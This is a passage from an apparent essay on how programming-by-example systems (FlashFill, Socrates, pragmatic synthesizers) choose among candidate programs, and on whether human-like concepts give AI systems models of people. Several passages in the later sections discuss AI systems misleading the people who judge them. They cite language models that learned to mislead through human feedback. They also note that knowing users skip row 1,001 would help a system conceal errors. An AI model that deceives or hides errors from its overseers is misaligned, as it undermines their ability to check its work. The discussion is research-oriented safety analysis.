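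Edamadaka and colleagues published their scores two months before Gröger and colleagues proposed their correction, so the scores do not include it. Edamadaka and colleagues' main measure counts shared neighbours, and this type of measure held up well for pictures and captions. They also used a global measure, distance correlation, to show convergence on small molecules, and that result is more likely to change.

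The study compares models with one another, not with chemists. Its closest link to human concepts is the three language models trained on human writing. When these received molecules as strings, they closely resembled the specialized string models, perhaps partly because both had read the same characters. But the language models also matched the models that read atomic positions, about as well as the specialized string models did, and shared characters can't explain that match. This is modest evidence that a system trained on physical data and one trained on human text can overlap in how they represent molecules.

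Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that existing materials models have not yet learned a universal representation of matter. They recommend training on a wider range of substances, including structures far from equilibrium. Such training would suit the designer of a domain-restricted AI, because the extra data would describe matter and contain almost no information about people.

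## How programming-by-example systems choose among programs

Physics may lead different learners to similar concepts of matter, but it doesn't determine the conventions people made up for columns of names, dates and addresses. Programming-by-example systems still often find the user's rule in such columns, and their designers have explained in published work where the necessary preferences come from.

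### The language behind FlashFill

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the method that became FlashFill. Sumit Gulwani, a researcher at Microsoft, began by reading Excel help forums to see what people wanted done to their text and how they asked for it, which was mostly by giving examples. In one exchange, a user wanted to pull telephone numbers out of untidy lines, and the expert needed three attempts. The first program took the twelve characters after the first "]", but the second line had no "]". The second program worked outward from the first hyphen and failed on a line with a hyphenated name. The third looked for any text of the form ???-???-????, and the user was satisfied.

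The expert could also have required the question marks to be digits, or the first three characters to be 865. Gulwani points out that these programs differ in general but may give the same output on every row of the user's sheet, in which case it doesn't matter which one she gets. This makes the grue problem less serious for spreadsheets than for emeralds, though a grue-like rule can still cause trouble if someone keeps the program and runs it on next year's data.

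Gulwani then designed a language that could express the forum tasks but was small enough to search quickly. A program extracts part of a cell by specifying where that part starts and ends. It can specify a position by counting characters from either end of the cell, or by describing the text on either side of the position, as in "just after the first hyphen". These descriptions use built-in classes such as digits, letters, capital letters, white space and individual punctuation marks. A program can also repeat a step, which Gulwani uses to shorten "International Business Machines" to "IBM" by taking each capital letter in order.

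People put information into the language when they choose these classes and operations, but less than the results suggest. In one task, "Dr. Eran Yahav" should become "Yahav, E." A person skips "Dr." because she knows it is a title. Gulwani's program takes the initial of the first word that has no dot after it, so it would turn "J. Robert Oppenheimer" into "Oppenheimer, R."

### How many programs fit one example

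*Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) uses the case of an Excel user to show how many programs can fit a single example. The user wanted to put "Mr." before each first name in a column, so he typed "Mr. Roger" beside "Roger".

FlashFill marks the ten points before, between and after the nine characters of "Mr. Roger", counting the space. It links each point to every later one, which gives 45 links, and each link represents one stretch of the output. To each link it attaches every expression in the language that would produce that stretch, whether by copying from "Roger" or by inserting fixed text. Any path along the links from the first point to the last is then a complete program. If $w(e)$ is the number of expressions attached to link $e$, the number of programs is

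$$N=\sum_{\text{paths }\pi}\ \prod_{e\in\pi}w(e).$$

An output of $n$ characters has $n(n+1)/2$ links but $2^{n-1}$ paths (256 here), so the graph stays small while the number of programs grows exponentially.

If a user's example turns "Roger" into "Mr. Roger", the "r" in "Mr." could be fixed text, the last letter of "Roger", or its first letter in lower case. Singh and Gulwani report that FlashFill finds more than 1,000 expressions that copy this "r" from the name and more than 10,000 for "Roger", which combine to give more than $10^7$ programs for the whole output.

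Every program that copies the "r" in "Mr." from the name is wrong. One that copies the first letter in lower case turns Simon into "Ms. Simon" and Benjamin into "Mb. Benjamin". *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (2018) gives a similar pair of programs that both fit the user's example, but one turns "Yoshua Bengio" into "Y Bengio" and the other into "s Bengio". Such grue-like rules are an unintended result of combining these languages' sensible operations in ways that no user would.

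When the user adds a second example, FlashFill builds a graph for it and keeps the programs that appear in both graphs. If there are none, it sorts the examples into groups and writes a separate branch for each, with a condition that decides which branch applies. Gulwani made the search use as few branches as possible, because a program with one branch per example would always fit the examples but never generalize. This preference contains no information about people, but it also keeps out many grue-like exceptions. For example, the search won't add a special output for hyphenated names as long as one branch covers all the user's rows.

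The same preference can lead the system to flag a user's example as a possible error. In one test, a user who wanted first names and last initials mistyped "Kimberley, J." for Kimberly Jones, between two correct rows. No single branch fitted all three rows, and the system found no condition that separated Kimberly's row from the others. It therefore reported a likely mistake and suggested "Kimberly, J." If its programming language had allowed a condition for that one name, the system could have treated the typing error as a rule.

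A programming-by-example system can produce the right output using a concept the user did not have in mind, as happened in another of Gulwani's tests. His colleague Ben Zorn wanted to add up visits to the web pages in a "pictures" folder. In his examples, he copied the number of visits if the address contained "pictures" and entered zero otherwise. The tool's language had no symbol for "pictures", but the tool still filled the column correctly. Gulwani found that the program counted slashes, which worked because all the picture pages, and no others, had six in their addresses. The rule would fail if someone added a page at "/um/people/sumitg/pubs/2012/paper.pdf", which also has six slashes.

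### From simple programs to likely ones

The system needs a ranking to choose among ten million programs. Gulwani wrote the first ranking by hand, starting from Occam's razor. It ranks programs higher if they join fewer pieces, locate positions by the surrounding text rather than by counting, copy text from the input rather than insert fixed text, and use wide classes of characters rather than narrow ones. He calls some of these choices "subjective" and says they worked well.

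Singh and Gulwani show why a few general preferences are not enough. In "Mr. Roger", the program should treat the single letter "r" as fixed text. Another user, who wanted first initials with surnames, typed "M.Sipser" beside "Mark Sipser". Her program has to copy the "M" from the input, because a fixed "M" would turn "Louis Johnson" into "M.Johnson". A rule that always treats single letters as fixed text, or always copies them, gets one of these tasks wrong. Other clues distinguish the two tasks. The "M" is a capital letter, copying it requires no change of case, and the expression for the first capital letter occurs often in practice.

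They therefore had a training procedure decide how much each clue should count. A program's score is a weighted sum of its features $g_1,\dots,g_m$,

$$f=w_0+w_1g_1+\dots+w_mg_m.$$

FlashFill uses three such formulas, one each for positions, pieces of output and whole programs, with 33 features in total. Some features record how often an expression occurs, and others record lengths or changes of case.

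Nobody had to label programs as right or wrong for the training. Each task came with five examples, and a program counted as correct if it fitted all five and as incorrect if it fitted one of them but not the rest. For each example $i$, let $R_i$ be the correct programs that fit it and $W_i$ the incorrect ones. The procedure adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\sum_i \operatorname{sign}\Big(\max_{p\in W_i}f(p)-\max_{p\in R_i}f(p)\Big),$$

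or rather a smooth approximation to this sum. An example adds 1 to the total if an incorrect program comes top and subtracts 1 if a correct one does. It is enough for any one correct program to come top, since all of them should give the outputs the user wants. This way of labelling has a blind spot, because a program that counted slashes would pass as correct if it fitted all five examples.

The 175 tasks came from the Excel product team and help forums. The table compares the two rankings when the researchers trained on about 30% of the tasks and tested on the rest. The averages come from ten random splits, and the other rows come from a single split with 123 test tasks.

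| | Ranking set by hand | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of examples needed | 4.17 | 1.49 |
| Tasks learned from one example | 0 | 91 |
| Tasks learned from at most two | 18 | 110 |
| Tasks for which even five examples were barely enough or too few | 72 | 4 |

The hand-set ranking mainly prefers small and simple programs, so its poor result is evidence that a preference for short rules isn't enough, at least in a language like FlashFill's. The improvement came from training on tasks that people had brought to Excel, which supports the claim that a useful bias has to match what users mean. But even when the researchers trained on only 20% of the tasks, about 35, the average number of examples needed rose only to 1.52. The test tasks came from the same sources as the training tasks, so the learned weights might do worse on other data, such as a chemist's.

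*The Three Pillars of Machine Programming* (Gottschlich, Carbin and colleagues, 2018) concludes from FlashFill that a system can cope with very ambiguous specifications if its designers tightly control the basic operations and impose strong preferences on how programs combine them. The designers can set those preferences by hand or let the system learn them.

### Asking the user

Even with the learned ranking, about a quarter of the tasks needed more than one example. To help users see where another example was needed, Gulwani's prototype ran the remaining programs on every row, filled each cell with the top-ranked answer, and highlighted the cells where the programs disagreed. In his tests, no task took more than four rounds of correction.

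Le and colleagues found that reading a synthesized program gives even programmers little confidence in it. They quote a certified Microsoft expert who said of one such program, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." Their question-asking component lets people judge a program's behaviour instead. Users can also reply with something other than a new example. For instance, they can mark part of the input as irrelevant, which removes every program that refers to it. In a sheet with a column of row numbers, marking that column as irrelevant would eliminate the reversal after row 1,000 along with every other rule that depends on the row number.

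A system can also warn of ambiguity before it produces any program. Kumar, Guttula and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems*, trained a neural network to recognize five ways in which a set of examples can have two readings. (This is a third Kumar, who did the work at IBM Research.)

| Examples | One reading | Another reading |
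|---|---|---|
| "AB_CD_123" gives "CD123"; "BDG_SJKL_535" gives "SJKL535" | End with everything after the second underscore | End with the last three characters |
| "Mohan Kumar" gives "Kumar"; "Merve Williams" gives "Williams" | Take what follows the space | Start at the seventh character |
| "19-11-1995" gives "19/11"; "10-11-2012" gives "10/11" | Take the day and month | Take the day and add a fixed "/11" |
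| "A1B-123-A2BD" gives "123BD"; "1A-53-GGAK" gives "53AK" | Begin with the number | Begin with whatever stands between the hyphens |
| "K 1 TFR 1" gives "1"; "Y 2 ECN 2" gives "2" | Take the first copy of the digit | Take the second copy |

In each case, one well-chosen extra example, such as a surname that starts at the eighth character, would resolve the ambiguity. The network doesn't have to predict which reading people usually intend, because the user decides. However, Kumar and colleagues derived the five types from operations that many DSLs share, so the network can flag only ambiguities of those types.

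The most recent of these systems asks about behaviour in general terms. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, built a tool called Socrates that presents multiple-choice questions. In their illustration, Alice wants to blur every face in her photo collection except her own. She edits one photo as an example, but the result also fits programs that spare anyone who is smiling, anyone who is blonde, or whoever stands furthest left. Other methods might ask her to edit a second photo, perhaps one of a crowd. Socrates instead describes an imaginary photo of three people:

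- Alice, who is blonde and smiling and not on the far left
- person X, who is smiling and on the far left but not blonde
- person Y, who is blonde but neither smiling nor on the far left

It then asks which faces should stay clear. The answer "Only Alice" matches the program she wants, "Alice and X" matches the one that keeps smiling people clear, and "Alice and Y" matches the one that keeps blonde people clear. Under the program that keeps the person on the far left clear, only X would stay clear, so the matching answer is "none of the above".

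Socrates scores a question by the share of programs that even the least helpful answer would eliminate. If $H$ is the set of remaining programs and $H_i$ the part of it that answer $i$ would leave, the score is

$$1-\max_i\frac{|H_i|}{|H|}.$$

Alice's question divides four programs among four answers, so it scores $\tfrac34$. The tool also subtracts a penalty for complicated questions.

Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on editing tables, transforming structured data files, editing images in batches and searching for images. Socrates found the intended program in every task, while earlier question-asking methods failed on up to 36% of them. People answered its questions 38% more accurately, in about the same time. Socrates uses a language model to phrase the options in English, although the user only chooses among them. A designer who wants to avoid components trained on human writing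 would need another way to phrase the questions, such as fixed templates.

Questions like these settle ordinary ambiguity well, because the rival rules usually differ on many inputs and the user can easily say which result she wants. In the initials example, one question about Beethoven is enough. Grue-like rules are harder to eliminate, because the rule must be among the candidates and the question must concern an input on which it differs. A question about row 1,001 would expose the reversal after row 1,000, but if 99 of 100 candidates agree on that row, the question scores only 0.01 and will tend to be asked late. Socrates continues until all the remaining programs are equivalent, so it should eventually reach such a question, unless its designers have excluded the relevant condition as too complicated to ask about.

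If the language has no row numbers, the system doesn't need to ask about the reversal. But the same kind of restriction would cause trouble for the bookkeeper whose sales-tax rate changes on 1 January. If the language can't compare dates, the programs that fit her December examples could all make the same mistake about January, and the system would have no reason to ask her anything. The designer still has to decide which changes of rule the language can express, however many questions the system can ask.

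### Inferring a rule from the user's choice of examples

Users choose their examples, and a system can treat that choice as evidence of what they mean. Someone who wanted to describe all strings of zeros and ones would be unlikely to give "00" as her example, because "01" would make her meaning clearer. Pragmatic synthesis builds this reasoning into the system by adapting the Rational Speech Acts framework, a model of human conversation that the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed in 2012.

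The method treats the user as a speaker and the synthesizer as a listener. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, set out the calculation in three steps. A literal listener $L_0$ eliminates programs that don't fit the example $e$. A speaker $S_1$ then favours examples that would lead this listener to the intended program $p$. Finally, a pragmatic listener $L_1$ works out which program such a speaker probably meant. If the speaker starts with no preference among examples, this gives

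$$L_0(p\mid e)\propto \mathbf 1[p\text{ fits }e]\,P(p),\qquad S_1(e\mid p)\propto L_0(p\mid e),\qquad L_1(p\mid e)\propto S_1(e\mid p)\,P(p).$$

Suppose there are only two programs, "zeros only" and "any mixture of zeros and ones", and the user can give only "00" or "01" as an example. The prior is flat, so each program starts with a probability of one half.

| | Zeros only | Any mixture |
|---|---|---|
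| Literal listener's probability after "00" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener's probability after "01" | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that a speaker who means this program gives "00" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Chance that a speaker who means this program gives "01" | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's probability after "00" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

For a speaker who means "any mixture", the example "00" has a weight of ½ and "01" has a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1½, gives probabilities of one third and two thirds. A speaker who means "zeros only" has to give "00", so after "00" the odds are 1 to ⅓, or three to one, in favour of "zeros only".

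If the user instead picked at random from the examples that fit, as in Xu and Tenenbaum's model of word learning, the chance of "00" would be 1 under "zeros only" and ½ under the other program, so "zeros only" would get a probability of two thirds. The literal listener gives it one half. The prior and the example are the same in all three cases, so the results differ only because of the assumptions about how the user chooses examples.

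Those assumptions belong to the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing an example if a given program is the right one. The system would prefer "zeros only" because of an assumption about how people communicate, even though its prior is flat. A designer who examined only the prior might wrongly conclude that the system had no human bias. Step 5 of the grue objection therefore has to cover the likelihood as well as the prior.

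Pragmatic inference doesn't resolve every ambiguity. If a user who wants initials can show "AT" for Alan Turing, which fits both readings, or a Beethoven example, where "LB" fits only one reading and "LvB" fits only the other, the same calculation gives each reading a probability of one half after "AT". The inference can also mislead if the user just filled in the top of her column and didn't choose her examples to show which program she wanted.

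Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, tested the idea by asking 30 people to convey a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, by giving a synthesizer examples. When participants could give only strings that matched the pattern, they succeeded 95% of the time with the pragmatic synthesizer and 51% with an ordinary one. The pragmatic synthesizer also needed 57% fewer examples. With the ordinary synthesizer, participants had to add strings that did not match, which they found hard to think of.

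These are large effects, but the test used a very small language. Vaithilingam and colleagues included only 350 patterns and 2,047 strings of zeros and ones, because the exact calculation needs a table with an entry for every pair of pattern and string, which is more than 700,000 entries. Such a table would be impractical for FlashFill's ten million programs for one name. The experiment also didn't compare pragmatic inference with a ranking trained on real tasks.

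Vaduguru and colleagues avoid the full table by training two neural networks, one to suggest examples for a program and the other to guess the program from examples. For each program, they sample some examples and some rival programs, do the calculation on that small sample, and save the most informative example. They then retrain both networks on the saved examples and repeat.

Eleven people tested the resulting synthesizers, conveying 340 patterns in total. The synthesizer trained on informative examples was 22.8 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on random examples, a relative gain of about 51%, and it did as well as one trained on examples written by people. The researchers describe their method as using no human data in training, but they used human examples for 40 patterns to decide which version of the network to keep, and they generated the practice patterns from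 templates based on questions that people ask in programming forums. Both networks also started from ByT5, a language model already trained on text from the web.

### Language models as synthesizers

A large language model can do the whole job without a specially designed DSL. Someone shows it the input-output pairs, it writes candidate programs in a general language such as Python, and ordinary software discards those that fail on the pairs. The model's own probabilities can then rank the rest. If a program consists of symbols $t_1,\dots,t_m$, its probability is

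$$P(\text{program}\mid\text{examples})=\prod_{k=1}^{m}P(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1},\text{examples}).$$

Python can easily express a reversal after row 1,000, so the ranking has to reject such rules, some of which FlashFill's language cannot express. It probably does this well for everyday tasks, because the model learned its probabilities from programmers' code, which rarely contains such rules. Gottschlich and colleagues had already pointed to public code repositories as training data in 2018. But the model is also trained on human text, and it learns far more from its training than how people format names. Si and colleagues found with GPT-3 that learned preferences can override a user's examples. Using such a model in a domain-restricted AI would bring back the human writing that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid, even if the user gave no written instructions.

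## Whether human-like concepts amount to a model of humans

Singh and Gulwani fitted FlashFill's ranking to requests from Excel users, so the ranking predicts which program a user probably wants. The ranking therefore counts as a human model in the wide sense that the grue objection uses, which makes step 5 of the objection true of FlashFill, but only weakly. The reason to avoid human models was dangers like deception, which would require knowing much more about people than that they often extract surnames.

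### Four kinds of information about people

A learner that extends examples as its user would could be drawing on any of four kinds of information.

| What the system has | Example | What it helps to predict about people |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts, which cover the same things as human ones | A detector that picks out the stones people call green | Nothing, until the system learns that people use the same categories |
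| Facts about perception and categorization | People recognize objects by shape more than by texture | What they will group together and what they will overlook |
| Assumptions about teaching | A user who meant "any mixture" would probably not give "00" | Which examples they will choose |
| Psychological knowledge of beliefs, preferences and susceptibility to persuasion | Many users check only the first few cells | What they will want, believe or approve |

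An instrument that measures reflected light can classify emeralds the way people do, although nothing in it refers to people. Someone who also knows the English word "green" can use its readings to predict what English speakers will say. FlashFill's operation for finding capital letters likewise matches a human concept. But the weight that the ranking gives this operation reflects a fact about people, because Singh and Gulwani derived it from what users asked for.

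Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a design that looks good. They use "human models" to mean models of those procedures. They worry about independent audits because modelling people raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement that checks them, so that each gives more information about the other. Knowing what engineers look for in a proposal would make a machine that designs transit systems better at impressing them, but having the concept of a station would not.

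The other dangers also come mostly from psychological knowledge. For example, a stray minus sign can make a system aim at what people most want to avoid, but only if the system has information about their preferences.

Facts about perception are harder to classify. A designer might tell a system that people identify objects by shape so that it sorts photographs as they would, but the system could also infer that people will miss a flaw in texture. Assumptions about teaching carry a different risk, because a capable learner might adopt the rule "whatever this person would choose as an example" instead of the rule the teacher meant. Both rules fit the teacher's examples equally well, but they give different answers in cases where something could fool her.

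### What sixteen bits can contain

Suppose a DSL contains about a million programs, and a ranking that treats them all alike gives the intended program a prior probability of $2^{-20}$. A ranking fitted to past requests raises this to $2^{-4}$. The gain is

$$\log_2\frac{2^{-4}}{2^{-20}}=16\text{ bits}.$$

To make up for the fitted ranking, the user would have to answer at least sixteen yes-or-no questions.

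Some of the 16 bits could come from a source other than people. If a general preference for short programs alone would raise the probability to $2^{-12}$, it accounts for 8 bits, and the past requests supply the other 8. In FlashFill, the requests probably matter a good deal, because the ranking based mainly on simplicity did so badly.

The gain on a task doesn't measure how much information about people the ranking contains. A system that gained 16 bits on each of 1,000 tasks would gain 16,000 bits in total, but it would use the same ranking every time. If the weight for each of FlashFill's 33 features takes 32 bits to store, the weights can hold at most 1,056 bits, the size of 132 characters of plain text. The designers' choice of features and operations carries further information, but anyone can read through the list of them.

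More computation doesn't get around this kind of limit. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the relevant mathematics, using Kolmogorov complexity $K$. The algorithmic mutual information between two strings is

$$I(x;y)=K(x)+K(y)-K(x,y),$$

the number of bits one saves by describing them together. If $f$ is a fixed program that always finishes, then, apart from small error terms, $I(f(x);y)\le I(x;y)$. Let $x$ be the requests that trained the ranking and $y$ a full description of human psychology. Fitting weights to the requests, or reasoning about the weights afterwards, cannot produce more information about psychology than the requests contained.

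Someone could learn from FlashFill's weights that users often want capital letters and seldom want a change of case. They couldn't learn whether users are afraid of spiders, because people with and without that fear would make the same requests about columns of names.

Even a few bits of information about people can be dangerous, depending on what they describe. The fact that most users don't check row 1,001 takes very little space to store, but it would help a system conceal errors far more than a thousand bits about surnames would.

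Kumar and Garrabrant discuss such traces as implicit human models. A request for a transit system is hard to state without describing its passengers. A puzzle contains more information about its designers when they have tuned it to encode problems that people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant also mention work by Shah and others that uses information about human preferences latent in the world. So every task that comes from a person contains some information about people, and the practical concern is how much and what kind.

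### The Garrabrant–Shah conversation

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed human modelling with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, and Bensinger (2021) published an edited transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Shah wanted to rate how much a system models humans on a scale from 0 to 10, because he thought a yes-or-no distinction leads to too many false statements. He claimed that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on what its developers want it to do, and much less on the source of its training feedback.

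They tested this claim on iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to train AI systems repeatedly on the work of human experts who have AI helpers. Garrabrant pointed out that the experts would also oversee how the system reasons. Even if the task is pure physics, their judgements about good reasoning could carry much of "the richness of being human" into the system. Shah agreed that while feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, feedback on the reasoning process will contain a lot of information about them, unless there is a correct way to judge reasoning that has nothing to do with humans. He said later in the conversation that he had not appreciated this point before.

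Shah guessed that feedback on the process might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten and add about 1% in a sales or marketing system. He said he had made up the figure of ten. The two guesses are consistent if the feedback adds a similar amount of information to each system. For example, a physics system that starts with 1 unit would gain 9, and a marketing system that starts with 1,000 would gain 10.

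In programming by example, the user gives feedback only on results, correcting an output without commenting on how the system found its program. But this feedback is independent of people only if something other than a person's impression decides whether a result is good. When a person's impression decides, the system can have an incentive to mislead that person, which it would not have if it learned from an ammeter. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites experiments in which optimizing for human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

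Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed since 2019. He now thought it was much easier to distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about people than to distinguish innocent reasoning about people from manipulation, so inspectors could enforce a simple rule against any reasoning about people. He imagined them checking for something like mutual information between the system and humans.

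Shared concepts would set off such a check too often. A machine that has learned the boiling point of water shares that information with every chemist, although the fact isn't about chemists. Donald Hobson, who was in the audience, suggested counting only the information that remains once one takes physics and other background facts as given. In Hu's notation, let $s$ be the system, $p$ a description of people and $w$ a record of the physical world. The remaining information is

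$$I(s;p\mid w)=K(s\mid w)+K(p\mid w)-K(s,p\mid w).$$

If a short program can compute $s$ from $w$, then $K(s\mid w)$ is close to zero and the other two terms nearly cancel, so the result is close to zero. A system that has only the concept of conductivity would pass this test. A system that prefers "LB" over "LvB" would not, because physics doesn't imply that preference. However, the answer depends on what $w$ includes. If $w$ includes a library, it contains most facts about people.

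Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly. A comment on a related post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a separate difficulty with the ordinary statistical version. Mutual information applies to quantities that vary, and developers can't repeat a training run in many worlds with different humans. They could instead train a second program to extract facts about people from the system's internal states, but if that program had learned those facts elsewhere, its success wouldn't show that the internal states contain them.

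Developers could try a very small version of the measurement by fitting one ranking to requests from Dutch users and another to requests from American users, then seeing whether anyone can tell from the weights which ranking is which.

Garrabrant also described a thought experiment in which well-intentioned aliens replace the human experts in iterated distillation and amplification. He thought the method should work about as well on physics problems. The same substitution helps sort the information in inductive biases by kind, since it works for some biases and not for others. Aliens who knew chemistry could teach a machine to ignore the date when it measures conductivity, but they would have had to study the people who use Excel to write FlashFill's ranking.

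### Whether a little information can grow

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano (2021) gives a reason to worry even about concepts. He wants a system that answers questions honestly, and fears that training will instead produce one that predicts what a human would say. Developers could try to prevent this by hiding information about people, but he thinks some will always leak, since objects people have made show how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. The system could reuse that knowledge to predict their answers. He says moderate leakage might be fine, but that he would be "quite uncomfortable" with it.

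He adds that training a system to answer people's questions already gives it enough information to infer how they see the world. He also distrusts any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system.

These arguments show that a shared concept can help a system learn about human psychology, but only if the system also has a reason to predict people and a way to keep learning about them. FlashFill has neither, because it searches a fixed language with fixed weights, but a research system that learned continuously from its operators' questions could have both.

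Shah made a similar point about capable scientific systems. He thought that avoiding human models would lower the risk from a system somewhat smarter than people, but he was much more worried about one of unlimited intelligence, which might meet people while seeking resources and quickly learn about them. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever. With a system that capable, the danger comes from what it can find out, and removing a few bits from its prior would make little difference.

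### Physical tests, formatting tasks and strawberries

Shah had raised a broader objection when Kumar and Garrabrant's post came out. He argued that each bit of information about the behaviour people want halves the set of behaviours a system might adopt, so the most useful systems will be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits. Such systems must understand humans very well, so avoiding human models artificially limits how useful a system can be. He allowed a possible exception for tools with formal specifications, but thought their usefulness would also be limited.

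The tasks below show where this objection applies.

| Task | What determines whether the output is right | What the machine needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers | A check of all 65,536 pairs | The definition of addition and a notation for numbers |
| A protein that binds to a certain molecule | A laboratory measurement | The target molecule and the required strength |
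| Initials for a column of names | What the user meant | Her conventions for names |
| A strawberry for Sally | An everyday concept, and facts about fruit and the human body | Enough examples or instruction to identify the concept |

For the adder, the test can cover every case, so a grue-like rule has no unseen inputs on which to differ. There are $2^{64}$ pairs of 32-bit numbers, too many to run, but a proof can cover them all. The specification might still omit something the user cares about, such as power consumption, which is why Kumar and Garrabrant call explicit specifications fragile.

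Many of the bits that select a behaviour need not be about people, as the protein example shows. A chain of 100 amino acids, each one of 20 types, has $20^{100}\approx 2^{432}$ possible sequences. Suppose one in $2^{40}$ of them binds strongly enough. A laboratory test that identifies one of these supplies 40 bits about which protein to make. Those bits come from chemistry, since the person supplied only the target and the threshold.

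If the protein is for a medicine, the designers also need to know whether it is toxic. This requires information about human bodies, which is much less useful for manipulating people than information about human minds.

Shah cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as an example of advanced scientific work without human models. But he would have bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without learning from people. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that imitating human thinking may be the best way to get good performance, and that the useful parts of that thinking may be hard to separate from information about human preferences.

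Shah's objection is strongest for an assistant that has to serve many people in ordinary life, because no instrument measures whether it has served them well. Formatting names is an intermediate case, because the machine has to learn conventions that only people could supply, but it usually needs only a few bits of information to do so.

The strawberry example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's. *Goal-concept identification*, an entry in Arbital, an online AI alignment reference, describes the problem of conveying "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either". It excludes side effects, such as the machine mugging someone for the fruit, philosophical doubts about what counts as a strawberry, and deliberate attempts to fool the user's sense of the word. The machine only has to distinguish edible strawberries from plastic ones and safe ones from poisonous ones.

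The obvious method is to show strawberries to the machine's camera. Arbital lists open problems with this, including one called "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". If every example is a red fruit in front of the camera, the machine might aim for an image of a red fruit. More information about the user wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since a machine that knew exactly what convinces her could make a better fake. Knowledge of biology helps more, because a strawberry grows on a plant and has sugars and seeds, while painted plastic does not.

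Hu's account of communication supports this. A person can usually teach someone what an avocado is with a few examples or a short description, because the learner already knows about fruit. Explaining horses to a culture that has never seen one takes much longer. Hu treats the examples as a small seed from which the learner reconstructs the rest of the concept, so sending fewer bits requires more computation. But this account still depends on a shared bias, because both sides must use the same reconstruction procedure. A learner with a grue-like procedure and a learner with an ordinary one could reconstruct different concepts from the same example.

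If the machine knows enough biology, a shared concept may be sufficient for ordinary strawberries, but this is less likely when the machine searches very widely for something that meets the criterion. A laboratory-grown lump with a strawberry's chemistry but no seeds might or might not satisfy Sally, and Miles's argument about unfamiliar cases suggests that the answer depends on what she cares about. The machine could ask her, or its designers could restrict it to fruit from a farm.

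### The case for giving AI human concepts

Some researchers want to deliberately give AI systems human concepts. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and machines must share concepts before anyone can try to give machines human values. A young child who thinks a taller glass must hold more juice will have trouble agreeing with an adult on a fair share, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume. The paper also describes an image classifier that used the word "wolf" without having the human concept, because it applied the word to the snow behind the wolves in its training pictures.

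They propose starting with a language model and connecting its words to images and other sensory information. Studies of child development would set the standard. Researchers might, for example, study when children learn to recognize an apple, what they learn from holding and biting one, and when they use the word reliably, then test machines for the same abilities. Conversation would correct the remaining differences.

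This is nearly the opposite of Kumar and Garrabrant's advice, and its first step uses a great deal of human writing. Rane and colleagues want communication with AI to be functionally equivalent to communication between people, which would take much more than shared concepts. A machine would also need to follow a speaker's intentions and notice when she has misunderstood. However, Rane and colleagues have in mind machines that live among people, such as self-driving cars, and they accept that unfamiliar ways of thinking may be desirable for discovery. A machine that designs circuits could be an exception of that kind.

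*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, shows why machines that infer values need to know about concepts. In its example, Alice walks through a city to get coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but sometimes the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realize that she can walk through the building, she will go to the restaurant, and an observer may conclude that she likes the restaurant better.

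Suppose an observer sees Alice make three trips, and the bakery is in a closed courtyard on two of them. She goes to the bakery on the first trip and to the restaurant on the other two. Assume she picks the place she likes less 10% of the time when she thinks both are open to her. The table gives the probability of these three choices under each explanation.

| | Knows about the unlocked buildings | Doesn't know |
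|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers the restaurant | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the buildings uses only the middle column and concludes with 90% probability that she prefers the restaurant. An observer who starts by treating all four explanations as equally likely concludes with 83% probability that she prefers the bakery.

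Rane and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated such choices in small mazes. A program that inferred only preferences was confidently wrong in the case like Alice's, while a program that also inferred how the walker understood the maze was right. They then asked 100 people to judge the same routes, and their answers were much closer to the second program's.

The calculation also shows how information about concepts can turn into psychological knowledge. The second observer assigns a probability of about 92% to Alice not knowing about the unlocked buildings. It could use this to show her the way to the bakery or to hide something where she won't look. A chemist's machine doesn't need such inferences as long as it takes its goal from an instrument and doesn't try to infer the chemist's values from her actions.

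More recent work on concept alignment has a more modest aim. *Alignment Games* (2026) treats differences in concepts as something for people and AI systems to repair while they work together, until they understand each other well enough for the task. How much information the system needs from people can then depend on the task. For example, the chemist whose examples were copper, silver and gold might need to answer only one question.
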